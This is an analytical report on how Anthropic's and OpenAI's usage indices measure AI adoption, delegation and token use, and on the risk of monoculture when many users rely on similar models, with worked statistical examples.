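Anthropic also estimates how much of each occupation AI has already reached. Its measure, observed exposure, captures the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude, as Anthropic explains in the June 2026 edition. The calculation amounts to

E = Σ f · c · w

summed over the occupation's tasks. Here f is the share of working time a task takes. The value of c is 1 if a language model could in theory speed the task up and Anthropic has seen enough work-related use of Claude for it, and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1 for fully automated use and 0.5 for use in which a person works through the task with Claude.

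An accounts clerk might spend 40% of her time entering invoices, 20% writing letters and 40% on the phone. If businesses have automated invoice entry with Claude, people write letters together with it, and nobody uses it for the calls, her occupation's exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or 50%.

In early 2026 Anthropic put observed exposure at 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data entry keyers. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations with no observed exposure.

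A task counts as covered once use passes a threshold, whether most programmers use Claude for it or only a few, so an exposure of 75% doesn't mean that Claude does three-quarters of all programming. The measure can also be too low. Language models could in theory help to authorize drug refills, but Anthropic hadn't seen Claude used for this. Pharmacies may avoid AI for legal reasons, or they may use a competitor's model. Claude users surveyed by Anthropic also put the share of their work that AI could do above their occupations' observed exposure.

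### Why editions are hard to compare

Until March 2026, each edition drew on seven days of conversations. A full week balances workdays and weekends but can fall at an unusual time of year. In the March edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reported that coursework had fallen from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February, and attributed the drop partly to winter holidays.

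Since the June edition, Anthropic has sampled conversations every day and published the results monthly. In the daily data, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample from that week would have greatly overstated how much people usually use AI for tax advice.

Continuous sampling doesn't remove the breaks between older editions, some of which come from changing the classifier. Appel and colleagues ran their August 2025 conversations through two Claude models. The newer model labelled 49% of them as automated, meaning that the user handed over the task with little further input, and the older one labelled 45%. For November, Anthropic switched to a third model and reported that the automated share had fallen by four percentage points. Anthropic calls the effects of switching classifiers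 modest, but the first two models differed by the same four points on identical conversations, so the classifier alone could account for a change of this size between editions.

The products have also changed, so "Claude.ai" in February and "chat and Cowork" in May don't cover quite the same activity. Programmers have been moving from the chat website to Claude Code, whose traffic the March edition counted under the API. The June edition combines chat with Cowork, a newer product that carries out longer tasks.

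Daily sampling hasn't led to faster publication either. Anthropic last updated its public dashboard on 26 June 2026, according to a copy from November.

### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages sent from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

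Signals sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing, according to what the user wants. A tenant's question about how much notice she has to give her landlord counts as asking. If she then tells ChatGPT to write the letter, that counts as doing, and if she adds that she'll miss the garden, that counts as expressing. These categories describe the form of a request, which is a weak guide to reliance. Someone who asks whether his chest pain can wait until Monday, and stays home because of the answer, relies on ChatGPT far more than someone who has it write a limerick.

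The data also break messages down by topic, work or personal use, the user's stated age, and whether the user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. The public map only ranks countries by messages per person, without showing how large the differences between them are.

OpenAI states that a separate series, Enterprise Signals, tracks adoption across industries and business functions, which makes it the natural place to look for the company use that the individual data leave out.

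| Index | Unit counted | Population | Main exclusions | Latest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chat and Cowork | Conversation | Users of Claude's chat and Cowork products | API traffic, Claude Code | May 2026 |
| Anthropic, API | One prompt and its reply (November 2025 method) | Customers who call Claude directly through Anthropic | Claude sold through other companies' clouds | May 2026 |
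| OpenAI Signals, individual | Message | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts | Company accounts, Codex | September 2026 |

The choice of unit can make a large difference. Half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produce a blog post or article involve at least 13 rounds, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Anthropic's index would count each as one conversation or session. Under OpenAI's unit, the typical chat or Cowork conversation would count as roughly 13 messages and the Claude Code session as one, even if the two posts were equally good.

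API records cause the opposite problem. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels them as separate tasks. A fifty-step agent job could therefore leave fifty records, each covering a fragment of the work.

### What people use Claude for

Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks in the November 2025 sample of Claude.ai, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, up from 21% in January 2025. By February 2026, the top ten's share had dropped to 19%. This was partly because use became more varied, with new users asking more questions about sports, products and home repairs, and partly because coding moved to Claude Code. In the API sample, where that coding went, the top ten tasks' share of records went from 32% in November to 33% in February.

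Computer and mathematical tasks remained the largest group on Claude.ai in February, at 35%. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations while coursework fell, so work's share was about 46% in both months.

Each sample contains a million conversations regardless of total usage, so a category's share can fall even as its use grows. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November and February, but the number of coursework conversations still rose if total conversations on Claude.ai grew by more than about 58%.

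Averages can also shift when new users differ from existing ones. In February, people who had signed up a year earlier used 38% of their conversations for personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. A surge in sign-ups would therefore raise the personal share even if existing users didn't change their habits.

The June edition classifies conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends. Recipe requests peaked at 6 p.m., and requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m.

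How people use Claude also varies by place. Coding made up more than half of use in India in August 2025, compared with about a third worldwide. In November, the share of use for coursework was highest in the poorest countries, and the share for personal purposes was highest in the richest. Anthropic notes that Microsoft's research found a similar pattern for school and leisure, which makes the result less likely to be peculiar to Claude. Among American states, the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs was the best predictor of use per person, accounting for nearly two-thirds of the variation.

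The most frequent uses of AI aren't always the most important ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes an Anthropic study of 207,049 sessions from researchers, published in November 2026. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

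### Tokens by task

Anthropic can see both the tokens a conversation uses and the task it involves, which makes its index especially useful for interpreting token totals. In the June edition, the company matched work conversations to occupations and grouped them by wage. A typical conversation in the top third used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the bottom third. The kind of output accounted for about 44% of this relationship, since better-paid occupations more often need products that take many tokens to generate, such as apps.

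This gives some support to the idea that token volume follows the economic value of work, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. As with the clinic's triage, a short question about whether two drugs are safe to take together can matter a great deal.

The API data also allow outsiders to estimate how tokens divide between tasks. For each task, Anthropic publishes its share of records, s, and its tokens per record relative to the average, x, with separate figures for input and output. The share of tokens that task i uses is then

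sᵢ · xᵢ / Σ (s · x)

where the sum runs over all tasks. If coding made up half of the records and used three times as many tokens per record as everything else, it would account for 75% of the tokens. Researchers could apply such shares to a token total from Anthropic if the company published one for the same traffic. The index contains only relative token figures, so this calculation can't show whether a task's token use is growing.

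### How well the classifiers work

Anthropic tested the new classifiers for its January 2026 edition against a human researcher's judgment. For Claude.ai, it used a small set of conversations that it had permission to read because users had sent feedback on them. These users may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so the classifiers could do better or worse on ordinary conversations. For the API, it used internal and artificial examples. It dropped the classifiers that performed badly and claims only "directional accuracy" for the nine it kept.

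A directionally accurate classifier can show whether a type of use is growing, but it may misstate that use's share and growth rate. Suppose 1% of conversations are about legal problems. A classifier that recognizes 90% of them, but also wrongly labels 1% of all other conversations as legal, would report a share of about 1.9%. If the true share doubled to 2%, the reported share would rise to about 2.8%. The classifier would correctly show an increase, but it would overstate the level and understate the growth. The problem is worst for rare uses, because even a low error rate among the many other conversations can produce enough false labels to outnumber the correct ones.

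In an independent check, Anthropic's estimates of the education needed to understand users' prompts were higher for occupations in which more workers have degrees. This supports the education measure but not the success measure, which relies on a Claude model to judge whether Claude completed the task. That model rated 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records successful. It has only the transcript, so a conversation still counts as a success if the baker's corrected spreadsheet causes someone to be underpaid at the end of the month. The API figure may be lower partly because some records are taken from the middle of a longer job, before anything was finished.

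Tables of use by occupation are also an unreliable guide to users' actual jobs, though they can show which kinds of work people bring to Claude. Managers made up 23% of the respondents in Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for other kinds of tasks.

### Companies measuring their own product

Anthropic has a financial interest in how these numbers look. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and cites its own use of Claude as a strength in its filing. The economics team behind the index also funds outside research, according to Anthropic's *Economics*, so some of the people best placed to criticize the index may hope to get funding from that team.

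This can happen without anyone falsifying data, because a company can choose what to measure and which results to emphasize. In the June edition, the heading above the token and wage comparison is "Cost tracks the value of work", a conclusion that suits a company that charges by the token. The text below it, however, describes the relationship as noisy and gives the pharmacists as a counterexample.

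Anthropic also publishes unflattering results, such as the 49% success rate. In March it reported that the average wage for the tasks people bring to Claude.ai had slipped from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. In the January edition, it had estimated from three months of change that use per person would even out across American states in two to five years. With three more months of data, it revised the estimate to five to nine years. Repeated editions make such corrections possible.

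Both companies let others use their data. Anthropic offers its full datasets for free and states that they reflect Claude use rather than the labour market as a whole. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) release Signals in *Download data and methodology* under a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt it with attribution. Economists have already used the data, and Anthropic points to a labour market study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that uses its distinction between automated and collaborative use.

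Outsiders can use the open data to recalculate an index, but they cannot relabel the conversations behind it because the companies keep the transcripts private. This privacy also makes the indices hard to replace, since no survey could record the contents of a million conversations with Claude in one week.

Comparing the two companies' data can partly substitute for access to the transcripts. If coursework declines on both Claude and ChatGPT in the same month, a faulty classifier at one company is unlikely to be the cause. This check is easier now that Anthropic has moved to monthly data from one week of conversations every few months.

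## Delegation of work to AI

Delegating work to AI, in the strict sense, means leaving choices to it. People also use the word for asking AI for an output and for using that output without checking it, but these can occur separately. Suppose a restaurant owner asks Claude to prepare a German menu for tourists. She could let Claude choose which dishes to offer and how to describe them, then have a German friend check every line. Or she could choose the dishes herself and print the menu without checking it.

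A classifier can identify fairly well from the conversation what the owner asked for, and it can estimate how many choices she left open by comparing her instructions with the finished menu. But it has almost no way to detect whether she checked the menu, because she would probably do that after the conversation ended. Token totals like Google's or China's don't measure any of these three things.

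Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a check on an AI agent's work that would not appear in the agent's log. A researcher named Hall had the agent update an academic paper with new data, analyses and figures. He then hired a graduate student to audit the work by hand, and the student found that the agent had missed some data and miscoded some of the rest. Heavy users may not have time to check everything. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

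### Automated and augmented use of Claude

Anthropic's index uses a classifier to sort conversations with Claude into five patterns, grouped as automation or augmentation. Automation covers two patterns. In directive conversations, the user gives Claude a task and gets the result with little back-and-forth. In feedback loops, the user hands over the task but sends corrections, such as asking for a more casual version of an edited email. Augmentation covers the other three: task iteration, in which the user and Claude work through something together; learning, in which the user asks for explanations; and validation, in which the user asks for comments on their own work.

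The table gives the shares for Claude.ai from Appel and colleagues. The figures for feedback loops are the automated share minus the directive share.

| Conversations from | Directive | Feedback loop | All automated | Augmented | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 14% | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 10% | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 13% | 45% | 52% | 3% |

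The automated share rose by eight points and then fell by four. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as file creation and memory between conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more. They still see a long-term trend toward automation, because November's share was above January's. A change of classifier alone can move the automated share by four points, so the fall after August and part of the rise before it may not be real. Feedback loops, which count as automation, are also easy to confuse with task iteration, which counts as augmentation, because both involve several rounds on the same piece of work.

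Anthropic reported in its March edition that augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again in February 2026 because people asked for more explanations and more comments on their own work. The June edition calculates automated shares for individual survey respondents but does not discuss a new overall figure.

About three-quarters of API records were automated in November 2025, and 64% were directive. Much of this is to be expected, because when a company has Claude sort incoming emails into fixed categories, for example, nobody is there to discuss each one. But Anthropic's sampling method probably widens the measured gap between the API and chat. Each API record holds a single prompt and reply, so a customer who sends six messages to an airline's support bot could leave six records, each of which looks like a request Claude completed without any back-and-forth.

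The API's automated share then fell sharply by February 2026. Anthropic's summary of the same edition says that augmentation in the API rose only slightly. If both are right, more records must have been classed as neither automation nor augmentation. Claude Code may be the reason. It had come to make up a large part of the API sample, and a small call from the middle of a programming job may not fit any of the five patterns. In that case, the automated share would have fallen partly because programmers were giving Claude longer jobs.

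### Is a directive request delegation?

Anthropic's index page treats automating work as delegating it to Claude. Translation is a hard case for this view. Appel and colleagues classify a request to translate a paragraph into French as highly automated, because the user gives one instruction and takes the result. But they also consider it low in autonomy, because the original text determines most of what Claude writes.

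For the restaurant owner's menu, this seems about right if she has already chosen the dishes. A translator has little to decide about "tomato soup" but much more to decide in a love letter or a contract, including how formal to be and which legal term is closest to the original. If the owner can't read German, she has to accept every choice Claude makes. A bilingual owner could send the same request and correct the result in two minutes, and the classifier would label both conversations directive.

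A conversation classified as augmentation can also leave most of the choices to Claude. If someone plans a holiday over ten rounds and answers "sounds good" to each suggestion, the conversation may count as task iteration, even though Claude chose the route, the hotels and the museums. Directive use is therefore better evidence that someone asked for a finished output than that they let the model make the choices in it.

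Anthropic separately measures how much users leave choices to Claude by having Claude rate each conversation's autonomy from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average on Claude.ai was 3.4 in November 2025. Chat users gave Claude more autonomy than API users did, even though API use was much more automated. Between November and February, both autonomy and augmentation rose on Claude.ai, the latter slightly, which suggests that the autonomy score and the automated share measure different things.

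The autonomy score is closer to the strict meaning of delegation, but it is fairly coarse. Software development and the management of everyday personal tasks both scored about 3.5, so the averages don't distinguish between Claude choosing the structure of a payroll system and Claude choosing what someone should cook.

The behavior of experienced users is another reason to keep the measures apart. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to use Claude in a directive way and more likely to iterate with it, and they brought it work that required more education. They may have learned where Claude needs correcting, or they may hand over whole jobs in Claude Code and use the chat window for the rest.

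### Tokens and autonomy

The June 2026 edition has some of the best evidence that token use is related to delegation. Anthropic sorted chat and Cowork conversations by what Claude produced and compared each output type's average autonomy with its median token use. Types with higher autonomy tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. Translations, calculations and answers to simple questions had the lowest autonomy. Apps, websites, games and presentations had high autonomy because there are many acceptable ways to make them. In work conversations, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation took about a fifth as many.

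A correlation of 0.68 means token use accounts for a little under half of the variation in autonomy between types of output. The correlation across individual conversations could be much weaker, because averaging removes the differences within each type. Some of the correlation probably comes from length alone. For example, an app needs a lot of code even if the user specifies every screen, and most of the tokens then go into carrying out the user's choices.

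In the comparison by wage, however, a large part of the extra tokens came from people who stayed involved. Conversations in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per round, and users went through 1.53 times as many rounds, which together make about 2.05 times as much output. Measured with logarithms, the additional rounds account for 59% of the increase. Anthropic says this involvement looks more like helping workers than displacing them.

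People stay less involved in Claude Code sessions than in chat and Cowork conversations. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on autonomy, and they scored higher for 26 of the 31 types of output that Anthropic compared. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people handed over the same tasks more fully, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. More capable models don't seem to be the main cause. Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of models, far more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Sonnet, a cheaper class.

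Anthropic's main example is the blog post that typically takes 13 rounds in chat but a single prompt in Claude Code. The Claude Code post is more fully delegated, but it could use either fewer or more tokens. If each round of the chat adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads everything each time, it reads 182,000 tokens over 13 rounds. With steps of the same size, a Claude Code session would read only 30,000 tokens if it took five steps, but 2.55 million if it took fifty, as in the earlier example. Token counts alone wouldn't show which post a person had worked on and which one the agent had written alone.

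Counting prompts can overstate how much users delegate, because a user may have made many of the choices beforehand. Many agents can load stored instructions, which might specify the readers, the tone and the topics to avoid. A ten-word prompt that loads five pages of such instructions leaves the agent fewer choices than the prompt's length suggests.

The pharmacists mentioned earlier are the clearest counterexample to any rule that links tokens to the amount of work people delegate. They earn about $68 an hour, compared with $24 for statistical assistants, but their conversations use a twentieth as many tokens. If both kinds of conversation replaced the same amount of working time, each token in the pharmacists' conversations would replace about 57 times as much paid labour, measured in wages.

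Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, but the tasks may differ in length. A statistical assistant might ask Claude to clean a long table of survey answers, which requires it to process every row, while a pharmacist's question about two drugs might need only a paragraph in reply. Converting tokens into delegated work at one rate for all occupations would then give the pharmacists' work very little weight.

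### What OpenAI found in Codex

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a coding agent, but people also use it to draft documents and analyse data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT among people with personal accounts, people with company accounts and OpenAI's staff. The paper counts only output tokens, so an agent that rereads its history doesn't inflate the result.

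The table gives their figures for the weeks up to 11 June 2026. The last column shows what Codex's share of tasks would be if a Codex task used 50 times as many output tokens as a ChatGPT question, as in the earlier example of a fifty-step agent task.

| Accounts | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex's share of tasks, assuming a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | under 1% | 16.5% | 0.4% |
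| Company | 17.3% | 63.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% | 91% |

Codex generated almost two-thirds of the output tokens for company accounts, but on this assumption it handled only one task in thirty. A count of tasks understates Codex's share of the work, because a Codex task usually involves more work than a question to ChatGPT. If each Codex task replaced ten times as much human work as a ChatGPT question, Codex would do about 26% of the work these companies gave to the two products. Nobody has published the true ratios, but Codex's share of tokens probably overstates its share of the work. Agents write commands, test their own output and try again when something fails, so Codex seems likely to use more tokens than ChatGPT for the same amount of work.

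A few heavy users also have a large effect on the token share. Codex accounted for 88.3% of all output tokens generated by engineers with company accounts, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. Among legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. A law firm with fifty lawyers could produce a similar gap if 49 used only ChatGPT and one used only Codex and generated ten times as many tokens as each colleague. Codex's share would be 2% for the average lawyer and 17% for the firm as a whole.

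OpenAI's own figures differ less. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's average employee generated more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex. But even a share of 99.8% covers only text that Codex and ChatGPT generated, and leaves out meetings, phone calls and everything else that staff do without AI. A company whose employees used Codex for ten minutes a week and never opened ChatGPT would have a share of 100%.

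OpenAI is also an unusual employer because its staff can use as much AI as they like, and it ran training sessions to encourage them to use Codex. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median researcher's output tokens grew 56-fold and the median legal employee's 13-fold. Johnston and colleagues attribute this growth partly to the switch from chat to agents, which can raise token use without any change in how much work people hand over.

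### Estimating the size of a request

The Codex study also tries to measure delegated work more directly, in hours. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, estimated from Codex conversations how long an experienced person without AI would need to do what the user asked. The conversations came from a random 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train models on their data.

In December 2025, 35.4% of the people in the sample who used Codex that month made at least one request that would take a person an hour or more. By May 2026, this share had nearly doubled to 70.2%. The share who made at least one request that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

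A user who makes more requests is more likely to include at least one large one, so these shares could have risen even if the typical request stayed the same. If every request had the same chance of being large, people would have needed to make about 2.8 times as many requests to produce the rise in the one-hour share, and about 14 times as many to produce the rise in the eight-hour share. The same increase in requests can't explain both, so at least some people were probably asking for larger pieces of work. But the shares don't measure what proportion of requests were large, or how many hours of work people handed over in total.

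To test the model's estimates, Johnston and colleagues had it judge 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the problems' difficulty ratings. The model can therefore tell easy problems from hard ones reasonably well, at least when they are short and clearly stated. The test provides little evidence about whether it can tell six hours of messy office work from ten. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

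The estimate also covers the work users requested, whether or not Codex completed it. A request for eight hours of work counts in full even if Codex fails after ten minutes. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) described the requests as estimated to "save" more than an hour of human work, but the study didn't measure time saved. A user who spends three hours explaining and correcting an eight-hour job saves at most five hours.

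The Next Web pointed out that all the numbers come from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Two of the study's six authors are university researchers, but OpenAI paid them as contractors, so they aren't an independent check. Still, Codex looks much less important outside OpenAI in the average-user figures than in the headline token shares, and a study meant only as advertising would probably not have included those figures.

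### From use to delegated work

Use tracks delegated work best when an analyst compares broad types of output within one product. People probably leave Claude more choices when it makes a website than when it translates a page, and the website also takes more tokens. The link is too weak to rely on for individual people or occupations. It doesn't hold up well across countries either. Appel and colleagues found that people gave Claude less autonomy in countries with more use per person, and no significant relationship between use and autonomy among US states.

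Comparisons between products are less reliable. The shares of users and tokens imply that the average personal Codex user generated at least 20 times as many output tokens there as the average active user did on ChatGPT. For company accounts, the ratio was about ten. Neither ratio measures how much more work the Codex users delegated. Sorting tokens by whether the model used a tool, as some analyses of OpenRouter do, helps only partly, because about 40% of exchanges with Codex involved no external tool and 22% of those with ChatGPT involved one.

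As people move from chat to agents, they probably delegate more work in each use. Johnston and colleagues argue that counts of users, chats and messages will therefore become less informative. Someone who used to ask ChatGPT twenty questions about a spreadsheet may now give Codex the whole spreadsheet in one message. Her message count falls by 95%, while her token count might rise tenfold. Delegated work has probably grown faster than messages and more slowly than tokens, but the range between those two growth rates is wide.

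Work delegated to AI can also continue after token use stops. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports on interviews by Anthropic's economists at 58 of its American business customers. The interviewees described 100 internal tools they had built with AI, 80 of which automated tasks people used to do by hand. A coding agent might use a few million tokens to write a tool that matches invoices to payments. If the tool doesn't call a model, it can then run for years without using any more tokens.

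## Monoculture and market shares in tokens

A society's AI use can be uniform in three ways. A few suppliers may provide most of it, so that an outage or price rise at one company affects a large part of the public. Models from different suppliers may have a common origin, such as the same open-weight model or the same training data. And models may make the same errors or produce the same ideas, whatever their origin. Token shares measure how concentrated suppliers are in the traffic they cover, but not whether models share an origin or make the same errors.

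Shared errors can matter more than the number of suppliers. Suppose three banks screen loan applications with models from three different companies, and each model wrongly rejects 10% of sound applicants. If the models err independently, the chance that all three reject a sound applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they err on exactly the same people, it is 10%. Out of 100,000 sound applicants, all three banks would reject 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Each supplier could have a third of the tokens in both cases.

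### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure the concentration of suppliers with the Herfindahl index,

H = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the market share of supplier i. If four suppliers have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, H is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. This is also the probability that two tokens picked at random come from the same supplier. Dividing 1 by H gives the effective number of suppliers, here about 3.3, which means that the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 suppliers of equal size. A monopoly has an index of 1. Some economists multiply the index by 10,000, so that 0.30 becomes 3,000.

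Outsiders can calculate the index for open-weight models on OpenRouter from published data. Aubakirova and colleagues list the ten largest developers by tokens between November 2024 and November 2025. DeepSeek came first with 14.37 trillion tokens (about 43% of the ten developers' total), followed by Alibaba's Qwen with 5.59 trillion (17%), Meta with 3.96 trillion (12%) and Mistral with 2.92 trillion (9%). The index for all ten is 0.24, equivalent to a market of 4.2 equal suppliers. OpenAI is fifth, presumably because the list excludes its closed models.

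The yearly figure does not show how much the models' shares changed. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-weight tokens on the platform. A year later, no model had more than a quarter.

Published figures for 2026 are too incomplete to calculate a precise index. Based on the daily volumes from Sacra quoted earlier, DeepSeek had about 24% of OpenRouter's tokens in the summer, Tencent 15%, Xiaomi 6% and Z.ai 5%. If one company had the remaining half, the index would be 0.34, equivalent to about three effective suppliers. If thousands of tiny developers shared that half, the index would be 0.09, equivalent to between 11 and 12 suppliers. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI split it evenly, there would be about six. These figures cover only one platform, which carries a small part of the world's traffic, and nobody seems to publish comparable shares for the whole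 market, whether by tokens, spending or users.

### Tokens, spending and users

The ranking of suppliers can reverse when market share is measured in spending instead of tokens. Suppose DeepSeek V3 processes 70% of a market's tokens and Claude Sonnet 4 the other 30%. At the 2025 prices quoted earlier, a Claude token costs about five times as much, so Claude would take 68% of the spending. The index would be nearly the same, at 0.58 for tokens and 0.57 for spending, because it depends on how unequal the shares are, not on which supplier has the largest.

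Counting users instead of tokens can also reverse a ranking. Among the company accounts that Johnston and colleagues studied, Codex produces more output tokens than ChatGPT but has fewer users.

Market share can be measured in tokens, spending or users. Spending is probably the best of these for judging a supplier's power over prices, and users for judging how many people an outage would affect. Judging the effect of shared errors would require a count of the decisions each model makes, which none of the three provides. For example, a clinic that uses a model to sort 200 patients a day would barely appear in any of them.

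### Diverse markets and diverse users

A market can look diverse even if nearly every user relies on just one model. Borri and colleagues calculated how each OpenRouter account's tokens were divided among models over the account's lifetime. In the median account, 93% of tokens went to the most-used model. The average index within accounts is 0.73, equivalent to about 1.4 models. The average of more than five models per account, mentioned earlier, overstates the variety in most accounts, because only 30% have used five or more.

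Some of this concentration comes from people who barely used the service. Half of the accounts were active on three days or fewer, and someone who sends four requests has little chance to compare models. But the data also understate concentration, because each version counts as a separate model. A customer who moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 appears to use two models, though both come from Anthropic and probably have much in common.

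Although 70% of accounts use at least two providers, only 60% use at least two models. An account can't use two developers without using two models, so "providers" here must mean the companies that host the models. A second host protects a customer against server failures at the first, but not against the model's errors, which are largely the same on any host.

Suppose ten hospitals together use ten models equally. The market's concentration index is 0.1 whether each hospital uses a different model or divides its work among all ten. In the first case, a flaw in one model affects every AI-assisted decision at one hospital. In the second, the same flaw affects a tenth of these decisions at every hospital, but staff have a chance to notice that the model's advice looks odd compared with the others'.

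### Why firms might choose the same algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm from a single vendor. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that picks second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would often get its own first choice, since two separate rankings often disagree about who is best. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under some natural models of how rankings go wrong, this makes an independent ranking more valuable to the second firm than an equally accurate shared one. The gain is

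E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the top two candidates in the firm's own ranking, σ₁ is the value of the top candidate in its competitor's ranking, and the last factor is 1 when the two rankings put different people first and 0 otherwise.

If the vendor improves the algorithm until its accuracy slightly more than makes up for this loss of independence, each firm does best by using it, whatever the other does. But a firm that uses it also hurts its competitor, because a more accurate first pick leaves a weaker pool for whoever picks second. Neither firm takes this harm into account, so both end up with worse hires on average than if both had kept their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer.

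The loss may not be large. Hedden and Raghavan call the gap in this model modest and note that it arises only under particular conditions. They also cite a later result that, when firms choose freely among shared and independent methods, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. Losing half the value would be serious, but that is the worst case. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

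A market can also do well on average while the same individuals or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the extent to which this happens "outcome homogenization". They propose that it increases when decision-makers share components, such as training data or a base model. In their tests, sharing training data reliably increased it, generally more for individuals than for groups. Results for shared base models were mixed and depended on how each user had adapted the model.

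The earlier reply about hiring has limits here. It was that a fixed number of jobs leaves a fixed number of people without one. In Hedden and Raghavan's example of film awards, every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize.

### Do different models make the same errors?

The largest comparison of models' errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers questions that both models in a pair got wrong on two public multiple-choice leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

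Having the same supplier explains little of the models' agreement on errors. On Helm, two models from one company agreed on errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. A one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5.5 points. On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture added 7.6 points and a shared company 6.6. The most striking pair came from different suppliers and so would be counted as independent in token shares. A model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

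The link between accuracy and agreement may be partly an artefact of the tests. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and the leaderboard will count this as a shared error. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, so accurate models would be more likely to choose them. The newest models they tested date from about 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

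The agreement rate also does not measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. Suppose two models each err in 10% of cases, and a person checks one against the other. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong in 1% of cases. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those, the comparison misses the error in 0.6% of all cases. If the models always err on the same cases, it misses the error in 6%.

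Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models score 60 résumés for 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. When the firms used different models, the share was about 20%, roughly what five or six firms ranking independently would produce. Some of the agreement between models was surely justified, since some applicants were a poor fit for the job.

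### Do different models write alike?

Open-ended writing has no wrong answers, so researchers measure how similar the texts are. For the main part of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests based on real users' queries and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Two embeddings have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

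Jiang and colleagues found that responses from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases. Two other models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, but both were Qwen models, so having the same supplier could explain the match.

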